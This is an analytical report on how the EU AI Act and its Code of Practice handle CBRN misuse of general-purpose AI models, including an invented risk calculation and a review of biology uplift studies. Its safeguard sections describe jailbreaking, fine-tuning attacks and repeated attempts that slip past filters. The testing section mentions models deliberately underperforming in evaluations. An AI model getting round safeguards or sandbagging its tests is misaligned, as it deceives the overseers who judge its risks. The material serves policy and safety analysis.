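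Recital 115 is mainly about theft and other security failures. The April 2024 text of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act uses the phrase "malicious use" only in this recital's sentence on cybersecurity. Providers protecting a model against "systemic risks associated with malicious use or attacks" should consider leaks, unauthorised releases, theft and the "circumvention of safety measures". Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the provider's safeguards, so securing the weights also helps prevent CBRN misuse.

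The more natural reading is that the recital assumes malicious use of a model is itself a source of systemic risk, although "malicious use" here could refer only to what hackers do to a provider.

### How the wording entered the Act

The two tests come from different stages of the legislative process. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, when general-purpose chatbots were not yet a mass product. The proposal already defined reasonably foreseeable misuse almost as the final Act does. Its main duties applied to systems with an identifiable purpose, and it had no separate chapter on general-purpose models.

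The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It wanted to extend the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes. Providers could have avoided these requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in their instructions. The Council's approach still relied on intended purpose, and it would have done little to stop a user who wanted a weapon.

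The European Parliament moved away from that idea in its position of June 2023. It proposed that providers of "foundation models", its name for large models with many uses, should identify and reduce "reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Providers would have had to foresee risks, not only misuse, which is much closer to the present Article 3(65). The final negotiations, which reached a political agreement in December 2023, created the separate category of models with systemic risk.

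The "international approaches" in Recital 110 are easy to identify because the negotiators copied some of their wording. In July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to give significant attention to how AI systems could lower barriers to entry for biological, chemical and radiological weapons. The G7 expanded this list in a voluntary code of conduct in October 2023. In the text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, organisations commit to consider CBRN risks, such as the ways in which AI can lower barriers to "weapons development, design acquisition, or use". Recital 110 uses the same words and also omits the comma after "design".

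Recital 110 leaves out one phrase from the G7 code, "including for non-state actors". The omission probably makes no legal difference, since the phrase was only an example in the code. The recital's words "potential intentional misuse" come from the Bletchley Declaration, which the EU and 28 countries signed at an AI safety summit in Britain in November 2023. The recital also repeats the declaration's phrase "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

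This history supports the view that legislators had CBRN attacks in mind when they wrote the rules on models. Opponents of that view can also cite it, because the White House and G7 texts were voluntary promises, and legislators put their wording in the part of the Act that creates no duties.

### Is the duty binding?

Under the broader interpretation, CBRN misuse falls within the binding definition in Article 3(65), and the recitals only confirm this. The definition covers serious effects on public health and public security, and Article 55 covers risks from a model's use. Helping someone cause an epidemic clearly fits that wording. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) uses the definition, together with Recital 110 and the Code, to argue that CBRN risks are central to what legislators meant.

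A provider could contest the duty by arguing that recitals are not binding. In *Nilsson* (1998), the EU's Court of Justice held that the preamble to a law has no binding legal force and cannot justify a departure from the law's provisions. The AI Act's articles on general-purpose models do not mention weapons. Legislators could have named them there, as they did in Annex II, which includes trafficking in weapons and in nuclear materials among the crimes for which police may use certain facial recognition. The provider could add that a law should make its requirements clear if it allows the Commission to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

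The provider would be right that a recital can't create a duty, but the broader interpretation doesn't need Recital 110 to create one. *Catastrophic Liability* calls the Act's recitals nonbinding but clarifying, and Recital 110 fits the ordinary meaning of "public health" and "public security" and contradicts nothing in the articles. The articles on models don't mention weapons, but this is weak evidence against the broader interpretation because they don't mention any other specific threat either, such as cyberattacks.

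The argument about penalties is better. Carey's *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025) argues that the Act turns systemic risk into a flexible but uncertain legal category instead of resolving the uncertainty. In the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026), Christoph Winter, the commentary's general editor, accepts that many of the most important provisions have more than one reasonable interpretation. But the uncertainty concerns matters such as how much extra help makes a risk specific to advanced models, and a large AI company could hardly doubt that a mass poisoning affects public health.

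A provider would therefore be much more convincing if it used test results to argue that its model adds no significant risk than if it argued that Article 55 has nothing to do with weapons. This dispute matters most for companies that have not signed the Code, because signatories have already agreed to assess CBRN risks.

### The Elcano Institute's criticism

*Risk without borders*, from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, is more pessimistic about the Act. It divides malicious use of AI into nine kinds of risk and compares each with the Act's provisions. It finds that the Act extensively covers only one, state surveillance and oppression. The Act partially covers four others and does not directly cover the remaining four, which include "bioweapons and chemical threats". Only the generic rules on risk management and incident reporting for models apply to these threats, and international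 weapons conventions remain the main safeguard.

According to the Institute, legislators chose this deliberately because developing and using biological weapons was already a crime before AI, and they did not want to duplicate existing law. The Institute accepts that this makes sense within the EU, but objects that countries that copy the Act will not copy all the other laws around it, and that the threat of prosecution is a weak deterrent when AI makes an attack easier.

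The finding accurately describes the articles, which have no rule on chemical or biological weapons. But "incidental" is too strong a word for the coverage, because a generic duty can be demanding and Recital 110 names CBRN risks. The Institute also leaves out the Code, which makes CBRN one of four risks that every signatory of its safety chapter must assess. Gardhouse and colleagues consider both documents and reach a more balanced view. They find that malicious misuse of AI agents receives relatively little attention in the Act, while the Code requires extensive measures to prevent it.

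Article 55, which sets out the duties for models with systemic risk, does not contain the phrase "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and a provider cannot escape those duties merely by showing that a use was unintended. In a further criticism, the Institute mistakenly claims that these duties, like those for high-risk systems, depend on the phrase, and worries that companies will exploit its vagueness. It points out that OpenAI has argued in court that the use of ChatGPT for self-harm was "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use" and so not its responsibility. The worry is reasonable for high-risk systems.

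The Institute's explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the EU has given companies duties to prevent acts that were already crimes. Making a bomb for a terrorist attack was already illegal when the EU required sellers of certain chemicals to check their customers. The Institute also noted that the Act did not directly cover AI-generated child sexual abuse material or intimate images made without consent. The 2026 amendment banned systems that produce them, although criminal law already covered much of this material. Legislators may have wanted to avoid duplicating criminal law in 2023, but they did not treat this as a fixed principle.

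The Institute is right about the gap in one important respect. Its category includes medical and drug-discovery AI that someone might turn to harmful ends, but the systemic-risk rules apply only to general-purpose models with advanced capabilities. A specialised tool can therefore be useful to an attacker and still fall outside the rules.

### Product-safety law or security regulation

Scholars often describe the AI Act as a product-safety law. Hacker and colleagues refer to its roots in that field and to its legal basis in Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national rules for the single market. Like product-safety law, the rules for models apply to a provider that places a model on the market, require it to deal with risks in advance, and would give it a presumption of conformity if it complied with a future harmonised standard.

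The resemblance to product-safety law is weaker for models than for high-risk systems. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Act's conformity assessments follow product-safety legislation, while lawmakers added the model rules later as a distinct framework. A model provider has to consider public security, arrange adversarial testing and protect the model from theft, which are more familiar tasks in counter-terrorism than in the regulation of household appliances. It does not test the model against an intended purpose or put a CE mark on it.

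The AI Act is based on Article 114, which is used for market rules, but a law with that basis can still aim to prevent attacks. The EU also used Article 114 for its laws on firearms and explosives precursors, which exist largely to keep these items from people who might use them to harm others. National security remains the responsibility of the member states, so the EU often regulates security risks by regulating trade.

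Even so, Article 55 is a mild form of security regulation. A provider must reduce the risk but can choose how, and it does not have to license its users, check their identities or turn anyone away. It must report serious incidents, but the Act defines these by the harm they have led to, so it would not have to report a would-be poisoner who gives up after the model refuses a few questions. A seller of explosives precursors, by contrast, must report a suspicious transaction even if no harm has occurred.

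The model rules are best understood as a security duty that the EU enforces with methods from product-safety law. This classification would matter if a court had to decide whether product law's usual assumption that makers need not design against crime also applies to models. Under that assumption, a provider could disregard nearly all deliberate CBRN misuse. A court would have trouble reconciling this with a definition of systemic risk that covers public security and a duty to test the model as an attacker would.

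## The Code of Practice: how a provider must assess and reduce CBRN misuse

The Code's Safety and Security chapter sets out what its signatories have promised to do about CBRN risks. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page offers the official text for download. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* divides the chapter into ten commitments, each with numbered measures. Under these commitments, a signatory identifies a model's systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the signatory adds safeguards and repeats the process.

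Signatories must complete the full cycle at least once before they place a model on the market. They also write a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document on how the company manages systemic risk across all its models.

Suppose a company is about to release Alder, an invented model that people will use as a chatbot running on the company's own computers. Alder took more than 10^25 operations to train and is good at chemistry and biology.

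### Identifying the risk and describing the attackers

Under Measure 2.1, Alder's provider draws up its own list of possible systemic risks, starting from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Whatever else it lists, the provider must include the four "specified systemic risks" in Appendix 1.4, the first of which is CBRN. It therefore cannot leave CBRN out on the grounds that Alder refused every dangerous question in a demonstration, or that last year's models could provide the same chemistry information. What Alder adds beyond older models still matters, but only once the assessment is under way.

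Appendix 1.4 defines CBRN risk as the risk of enabling "attacks or accidents". This includes significantly lowering the barriers to entry for "malicious actors" and significantly increasing the impact they could achieve, at any stage from the design of a weapon or material to its use. A model can therefore pose this risk by making a beginner capable of an attack or by helping an expert carry out a worse one. The appendix does not set a numerical threshold for "significantly".

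The word "accidents" extends the definition to harm that nobody intends, such as when a laboratory worker relies on a wrong answer from Alder and releases something toxic by mistake. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that measures might need to differentiate between intentional and unintentional risks. The final chapter has a single procedure for both, although intent affects several of its steps.

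Intent first affects the sources of risk that the provider has to consider. Appendix 1.3 lists a model's CBRN capabilities, its access to tools, how the provider distributes it and how easily someone could remove its guardrails. It also lists "the potential number, capacity, and motivation of malicious actors to misuse the model". Alder's provider therefore has to consider people who might use the model to poison others.

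The provider then writes scenarios under Measure 2.2, each describing a situation in which the risk might become real. The measure sets no minimum number and requires only an "appropriate" level of detail. Alder's provider might describe a lone attacker with school-level science and a small group that includes a trained chemist, and add the laboratory accident as a separate scenario. These choices matter because the provider later has to match its tests to the attackers in its scenarios, so if it describes only unskilled attackers, it will not test Alder against skilled ones.

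### Testing what the model can do

The provider starts its analysis with information that does not depend on Alder, such as past incidents, expert interviews and the abilities of competing models. It must then run evaluations that are at least state of the art. Samwald and colleagues give examples ranging from sets of questions to human uplift studies, including proxy evaluations, which use unclassified material to replace tests that would require classified material. The provider can choose among these methods and does not have to run an uplift study, but it must do some open-ended testing to look for abilities that nobody predicted.

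A chatbot's refusal to answer a question does not show that the underlying model can't answer it. Appendix 3 therefore requires "elicitation", technical work to bring out a model's best performance. Testers might retrain the model, connect it to tools or give it more time to reason. At a minimum, they have to match the elicitation skills of the "misuse actors" in the provider's scenarios. If one scenario includes a group with a good programmer, Alder's testers have to do what a good programmer could do. They should also get access to the version of Alder with the fewest safeguards, and they must guard against the model deliberately performing badly in tests.

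The testers also check whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has got round them and how likely they are to become less effective. The more the provider relies on a safeguard to justify releasing Alder, the more thoroughly it must test that safeguard.

Evaluation teams need expertise in both the technical work and the risk itself. A doctorate or three years' work in a relevant field would typically be evidence of this. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, which helps protect staff from pressure to launch quickly.

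The provider must also bring in independent external evaluators, with two exceptions. The first applies when the provider has searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could matter for CBRN, since relatively few people are likely to have knowledge of weapons, experience of testing AI models and the necessary security arrangements.

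The second exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Alder would qualify if it scored no higher than the older model on suitable light-weight benchmarks, if it created no materially different scenarios, and if there was no other reason to expect more risk. The provider then doesn't have to repeat expensive tests on a slightly smaller version of a model it has already assessed. But a model that was on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025 can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's procedure. The provider must know the older model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable, which is a weaker assurance than a completed assessment. This should matter less as new models overtake those of 2025.

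### An invented estimate of the risk

Measure 3.3 requires the provider to model the ways Alder could contribute to an attack, and Measure 3.4 requires it to estimate the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be a word such as "moderate", a cell in a matrix or a probability distribution. Numbers are optional, but a small calculation shows which assumptions affect the result most.

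Every figure in this example is invented. Suppose 100 people a year attempt a certain kind of attack, and each has a 0.1% chance of success without Alder. The expected number of successes is 100 × 0.001 = 0.10 a year, or one every ten years on average. If Alder with no safeguards raises each person's chance to 0.3%, the expected number rises to 0.30 a year.

Alder's added help is the difference between 0.1% and 0.3%, or 0.2 percentage points. Safeguards can remove some or all of that difference, but they cannot do anything about the 0.1% that attackers would have had anyway. With N attempts, a chance of success of p₀ without the model and p₁ with it, and safeguards that stop a share s of the added help, the calculation is:

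Expected successes = N × [p₀ + (1 − s) × (p₁ − p₀)]

| Situation | Chance of success per attempt | Expected successes a year | Average gap between successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Alder | 0.10% | 0.10 | 10 years |
| Alder without safeguards | 0.30% | 0.30 | About 3 years |
| Safeguards stop 90% of the added help | 0.12% | 0.12 | About 8 years |
| Safeguards stop 50% of the added help | 0.20% | 0.20 | 5 years |

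With the better safeguards, Alder adds 0.02 successful attacks a year. If a successful attack would kill 1,000 people on average, that is 20 expected deaths a year, although in most years there would be none. With the weaker safeguards, it is 100 expected deaths a year. The Code has no fixed severity scale, unlike the EU's scoring method for consumer products, so a provider can measure severity by the number of victims.

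Some of the inputs are close to guesswork. Nobody can run thousands of real attempts to find out whether the chance of success is 0.1% or 0.01%, and the number of would-be attackers is almost as hard to estimate. If there were 10 attempts a year instead of 100, every figure in the third column would be a tenth as large. But the ratios between the rows would stay the same, so the estimate may be more useful for comparing safeguards than for predicting attacks.

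The model may also affect the number of attempts, since a lower barrier to entry could lead people to try who otherwise would not. If Alder's release raised the number of attempts from 100 to 150, the expected number of successes would be 0.18, even with safeguards that stop 90% of the added help.

### Why attackers make the estimate fragile

The 90% is the least reliable input, because someone who wants help with a poison will look for the requests that a safeguard misses. Once they find one, the safeguard's average performance matters very little to them. By contrast, a manufacturer can test a sample of hammers and trust the result, because a hammer head breaks at much the same rate whatever its owner wants.

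Suppose the 90% came from a test in which Alder's filters blocked nine out of ten dangerous requests. An attacker who makes ten requests, each with an independent 10% chance of getting through, has a 65% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.9^10). If every attacker did this, and one such request were enough to get the full added help from Alder, the expected number of successful attacks would be about 0.23 a year, nearly double the 0.12 in the table.

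Real attempts are not independent. An attacker may learn from each refusal and do better than this, or the provider may notice the pattern and close the account after the third try. Attackers can also share what they find, so one person's discovery could weaken the safeguard against everybody on the same day. People capable of carrying out an attack are probably also better than average at getting round filters, so safeguards that stop 90% of people may stop much less than 90% of the danger.

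The chapter's rules on adversarial testing, monitoring after release and the safety margin all address this problem. Even with these rules, the 90% is not a stable property of the model, so a provider that relies on such a figure has to keep measuring it.

### Tiers, the safety margin and the decision to release

The provider must then decide whether the risk is acceptable. For some systemic risks it can choose its own kind of test, but for the four specified risks Measure 4.1 requires risk tiers. The provider must define these tiers in terms of the model's capabilities, and can also use other metrics, such as risk estimates. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached.

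Capabilities are a sensible basis for the tiers because testers can observe them, unlike future attackers. To define a tier that its models have not yet reached, the company must decide in advance what would count as more dangerous. Its Framework must describe the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when one of the company's models will pass the highest tier reached so far.

Suppose Alder's provider tests beginners on a harmless exercise that resembles one stage of an attack. The provider decides that Alder will reach the first tier if it raises their success rate by 20 percentage points, and the second if beginners using it do as well as trained scientists. The measured gain is 17 points, so Alder seems to fall just short of the first tier.

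The safety margin may change that conclusion. It has to allow for improvements in the model after the test, errors in the test, and safeguards that people circumvent or disable. If Alder's testers think that more skilled elicitation could have added five points, the provider should treat the model as having reached the first tier and apply that tier's safeguards. The chapter doesn't set the size of the margin, which only has to be appropriate for the risk.

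The chapter also doesn't define an acceptable risk. In the invented estimate, Alder with good safeguards raises the expected number of attacks from 0.10 to 0.12 a year. Companies could disagree about whether that increase is acceptable, and Measure 4.1 has no rule on whether they can weigh Alder's value to medicine against it. Each company would have to explain in its Framework how its criteria keep the risk acceptable.

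Under Measure 4.2, a signatory can develop, use or sell a model only if it has found the risks acceptable, so it may have to stop work on a model before releasing it. If the risks are too high, or will foreseeably become so, it must take suitable measures before proceeding, such as withholding the model, restricting access, withdrawing it from the market or recalling it. Alder's provider can withdraw its model by switching off a service, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do.

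### Safeguards against misuse and theft

Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". Its examples of such pressure are jailbreaking, in which a user writes prompts that get round the model's safeguards, and fine-tuning attacks, in which someone retrains the model to remove them.

The provider can choose its methods. Samwald and colleagues suggest filtering the training data, monitoring questions and answers, training the model to refuse certain requests and opening access in stages, for instance to vetted users first. In their recitals, they encourage precise methods that reduce biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", and accept that precision takes more effort. Alder's provider could satisfy worried colleagues by blocking all questions about viruses, but it would lose virologists as users.

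Whether a safeguard is robust depends on how the provider distributes the model. Alder runs on the provider's own computers, so its filters stay in place and the provider can improve them. If the provider planned to let people download Alder, it would have to rely more on what it removed from the model before release, or keep the weights private at first.

In the invented estimate, someone who stole Alder's weights would bypass the filters on the official service, and their chance of success would return to about 0.3%. Commitment 6 therefore requires the provider to protect the weights. The provider must plan for dishonest insiders, other expected attackers and, at a minimum, a non-state group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals spending several months and up to €1 million. Government hackers are covered only as "other expected threat actors", but the developer of a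 leading model would find it hard to argue that it doesn't expect them.

The provider is exempt from this commitment if its model's capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download, because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one available for free. The exemption does not specify which capabilities to compare, and a model that is worse overall can still be better at chemistry. Under the recitals, signatories are to interpret the chapter in light of its aim of reducing systemic risks, so the better reading seems to be that providers should compare the capabilities relevant to each risk.

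### The Model Report

The provider must send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report setting out its reasoning. In it, the provider must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. It must also compare the risk that remains with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model. The report includes the relevant test results and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office does not have to rely on examples the provider picked to look good.

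The AI Office may not have the full report when the model goes on sale, because a signatory acting in good faith can send an interim report and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later. The interim report must contain the explanation of why the risks are acceptable, but the test results can follow.

The public may see much less, because a signatory must publish summaries of its Framework and Model Reports only if publishing them is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. It can also remove details from the summaries that would help attackers or reveal commercial secrets.

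The main deadlines in the chapter are these:

| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Confirm the Framework | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model, and at least two weeks before release |
| Give the AI Office the Framework or an update | Within five business days of confirming it |
| Review the Framework | Every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to doubt it |
| Give the AI Office the Model Report | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
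| Update the report after a deliberate change that undermines its reasoning | Before the change reaches the market |
| Update the report on the company's most capable models | At least every six months, with some exceptions |
| Give the AI Office an updated report | Within five business days of confirming it, with the same possible extension |

### Monitoring and incident reports

After release, the provider must watch for signs that its assessment was wrong. It can collect reports from users, look at how people use Alder and follow public forums. It must also give enough independent evaluators free access to Alder, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless Alder counts as similarly safe or safer for the risk in question. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the AI Office and signatories discussed in July 2026 how information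 on real-world use could support these assessments.

Suppose someone uses Alder in preparing a poisoning, and a person dies. The provider must send the AI Office a first report within ten days of learning that its model was involved. This duty applies if the model's involvement led to the death "directly or indirectly", or if the provider suspects with reasonable likelihood that it did. The provider must therefore report even though the poisoner chose to kill. The deadline is 15 days if the victim survives with serious injuries, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of Alder's weights, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

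The provider must send further reports at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report covers the causes, including what the poisoner typed and whether they got round a safeguard. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

A provider may find it harder to learn of the incident than to meet the deadline. Police are unlikely to contact a provider after every suspicious death, and a poisoner may have got information from several places. Signatories must therefore also review police and media reports, social media and research papers. The developer of a downloadable model depends heavily on this material because it cannot see what people type into their own copies.

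If the police arrest the poisoner before anyone is harmed, the incident is a "near miss". The provider doesn't have to report it separately, but may have to update its Model Report if the incident undermines its reasons for accepting the risk.

### How the drafters chose the four risks

The first draft of the Code, from November 2024, listed six risks, according to the law firms DLA Piper and Gilbert + Tobin. Besides early versions of the present four, it included large-scale discrimination and the automated use of AI in AI research.

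The recitals to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) distinguish "selected" systemic risks from "additional risks for consideration". MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* places risks to fundamental rights, such as surveillance and privacy infringements, in the additional group. By the third draft, in March 2025, the list of selected risks had shrunk to four. METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, wrote an example of a company's Framework based mainly on that draft. The example covers the same four risks as the final Code.

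The two entries discarded from the main list still appear elsewhere. The ability to automate AI research is now among the capabilities that can give rise to a systemic risk, and discrimination is among the examples that signatories must draw on when they compile their own list. CBRN was on the main list in every draft.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) reports that more than 1,000 stakeholders advised the drafters, including model providers, academics and civil society organisations. The drafting chairs received 427 submissions to an opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second.

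### Hugging Face's case against the priority for CBRN

Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, was among the sharper critics of the first draft. Its *EU AI Act* (2024), published that December, described contributions to CBRN risks as "a remote concern" on the evidence then available. The company thought the drafters had adopted categories from the safety policies of a few large developers, who would find it easiest to agree to what they were already doing.

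The company was more worried about unintentional harm from immature AI in important services. Its examples included faulty AI-written code causing a worldwide outage like the one that followed a failed update by the security firm CrowdStrike in 2024. It wanted independent researchers to establish which risks were serious, using information from developers. It also feared that small developers would struggle with risks that had no shared, tested solutions.

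The point about evidence was reasonable for the models of 2024, but it is now out of date because researchers have since run uplift experiments on much more capable ones. Even in 2024, an unlikely harm could still be a large risk, because the Act combines probability with severity. The invented estimate for Alder assumes only one success in several years, yet the expected number of deaths is still substantial.

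Its suspicion about the large developers is better founded, because the companies did help to put CBRN on the agenda. The drafters could reply that they took CBRN from Recital 110 of the Act and not from company policies, but the recital's wording comes partly from promises the companies made to the White House. Their influence may help explain why this risk got onto the list more easily than others, but it doesn't make the risk unreal. Governments had worried about chemical and biological weapons long before commercial chatbots existed.

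The final chapter partly addresses the concern about small developers by letting small and medium-sized companies shorten their Model Reports and ask the AI Office for help with external evaluations. These companies must still assess all four risks if they provide a model with systemic risk.

### The neglect of fundamental rights

Hacker and colleagues object that the list of four specified risks barely covers fundamental rights, which are one of the five broad types of risk. These rights appear only under harmful manipulation, and to a limited extent. They think large-scale discrimination and false information could threaten society on a scale comparable to the listed risks. They attribute the list to a compromise between people who wanted to concentrate on extreme risks and people who gave equal weight to harms that may already be affecting many vulnerable individuals.

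They acknowledge that these harms can still enter the assessment through the provider's own list under Measure 2.1, but doubt that providers and the AI Office will give them much attention in practice. The structure of the chapter supports that doubt. Alder's provider must assess CBRN misuse and set measurable tiers for it whatever it thinks of the risk. It can leave out discrimination if it concludes that Alder creates no systemic risk of that kind, and even if it includes it, it can avoid tiers by showing that they are unsuitable.

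The Act's focus on the most advanced models provides some basis for the difference, since discrimination is a familiar problem with much older and simpler models. Other EU laws also deal with discrimination and privacy, whereas a ban on chemical weapons does little to make a chatbot refuse to help someone planning a poisoning. These are better reasons for the drafters' reading of the Act than for the Act itself. Hacker and colleagues argue for adding to the list, so CBRN could stay on it.

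### Who decides what is acceptable?

Carey raises the more basic problem that key decisions about systemic risk end up with the companies that create it. Writing about the drafts, Carey argues that developers' technical expertise may let them limit which risks count, probably to those they can measure and model. Providers also took part in the process that produced the Code. The result could be self-regulation that looks like legal compliance.

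On the choice of risks, the final text largely answers this objection for CBRN. Independent experts wrote it, and the AI Office selected them partly for their lack of financial interests. A signatory cannot remove CBRN from its assessment, test only the version of its model trained to refuse harmful requests, or skip external evaluators merely because they are inconvenient. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a guest commentary published two days after the Code, describes the Code as a powerful incentive for "measurably safer practices".

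The objection is much stronger when applied to the tiers. Alder's provider writes the scenarios, chooses the exercise for beginners, sets the first tier at 20 percentage points and decides that 0.12 expected attacks a year is acceptable. A competitor could choose an easier exercise and a threshold of 40 points, and the same model would need fewer safeguards. Companies' actual tiers do differ. A company under commercial pressure can also revise its tiers, as long as it records and explains the change.

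Some reasons to leave these choices to providers, at least for now, are that scientists have not agreed on how much uplift is too much, that a number fixed in July 2025 might already be useless, and that companies know their own models best. But how much risk the public should bear is not a technical question, and these reasons don't explain why the company should make the final decision on it.

The signatory doesn't legally have the final say on its tiers. It has to justify them to the AI Office, and the Commission can disagree and require stronger safeguards. If the Commission rejected a threshold that was plainly too lenient, Carey's objection would be much weaker. But if it accepted whatever tiers companies proposed, the providers would in practice be setting the limit on CBRN risk.

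## Experiments on whether AI models help people towards biological weapons

A provider that sets its own risk tiers needs to measure which tier its model has reached. For CBRN misuse, the question under the Code is whether a model significantly lowers the barriers to an attack or increases its impact. Researchers can't test this with real attacks, so they give volunteers harmless tasks that resemble part of the work and compare those who have an AI model with those who have only the internet. Nearly all the published trials concern biology, and they have found large gains on written tasks but small and uncertain ones in the laboratory.

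According to the newest analysis, from November 2026, part of the explanation is that the AI models in the largest laboratory trial often gave bad advice, and that models released since then no longer make several of the same mistakes.

### The largest laboratory trial

Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran that trial from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone.

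The participants spent eight weeks in a laboratory on five tasks that modelled virus production, using a harmless virus. They had safety training but no instructions, and had to work out which materials and equipment to use. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous content.

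Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few people finishing, chance could easily explain the difference. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Its lead was clearest in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

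After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have slightly reduced people's chances of success or more than doubled them. A tenfold increase is very unlikely, at least for novices using the models of mid-2025.

The trial was too small for the success rates it produced. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so its finding of no significant difference is weak evidence that AI made no difference.

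A smaller pilot had the same problem. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a 2025 study of ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, none of whom had worked in a biology laboratory before. The study found no significant difference between participants who had an AI model and those who had only the internet.

### The advice the models gave

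In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the Active Site participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. The three researchers work with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, a research institute. They focused on one task in which participants had to choose the right materials, using only a computer, before doing anything by hand.

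The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that practical skill was the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had asked for a mix of right and wrong items. According to the notebooks, 27 people in the AI group used the wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 people whose approach could have worked, so the success rate for the practical part may have been as high as 41% (12 out of 29) rather than 21% (12 out of 56).

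The 41% may overstate how well everyone else could have done with better advice, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Even so, the reanalysis makes it hard to attribute the trial's result to poor laboratory technique alone. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2025 models handled badly written questions much worse than 2026 models did, which matters because novices write a lot of them. They expect a new trial to find more uplift, but nobody has shown this yet.

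### Written and computer-based tasks

AI helped novices much more when they worked at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments. Ten, who had studied subjects such as English or philosophy, alternated between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, each worked either with AI or without it. The researchers estimated that AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

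AI made the novices about three and a half times as accurate, which is a large gain. The study describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, which compare successes with failures. For example, a 5% success rate means odds of 1 to 19.

The novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. In a test of practical virology, for example, the novices with AI scored 27.7%, experts 22.2% and novices without AI 5.1%. The experts may have been at a disadvantage, because they had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

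AI made no clear difference on one long design task, where novices scored 53% with it and 58% without. Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because they had given everyone the key scientific paper. Missing instructions and refusals by the models make the result harder to interpret, but it suggests that much of a model's value to a novice comes from finding the right source.

The study's conclusion about safeguards is less convincing. Almost 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, and the researchers infer that these safeguards hardly reduce misuse. But the participants were answering test questions, and at least one of the tests leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so the models may have been right to answer many of the questions.

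The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found a large effect on written work. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it reported that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible laboratory instructions for a task involving viruses, compared with a group using only the internet. AISI scored the instructions against a list of essential components and checked some of them in a real laboratory. The odds ratio alone does not show how many people succeeded. For example, a success rate of 10% without AI would imply about 34% with it, while a rate of 50% would imply about 82%.

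| Study | Participants | Task | Result with AI, compared with the internet alone | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Eight weeks of laboratory work | Success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely | 0.74 to 2.62 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Biology problems on a computer | Odds of a correct answer 4.2 times as high | 2.6 to 6.9 |
| AISI | Non-experts | Writing laboratory instructions | Odds of feasible instructions 4.7 times as high | 2.8 to 7.9 |

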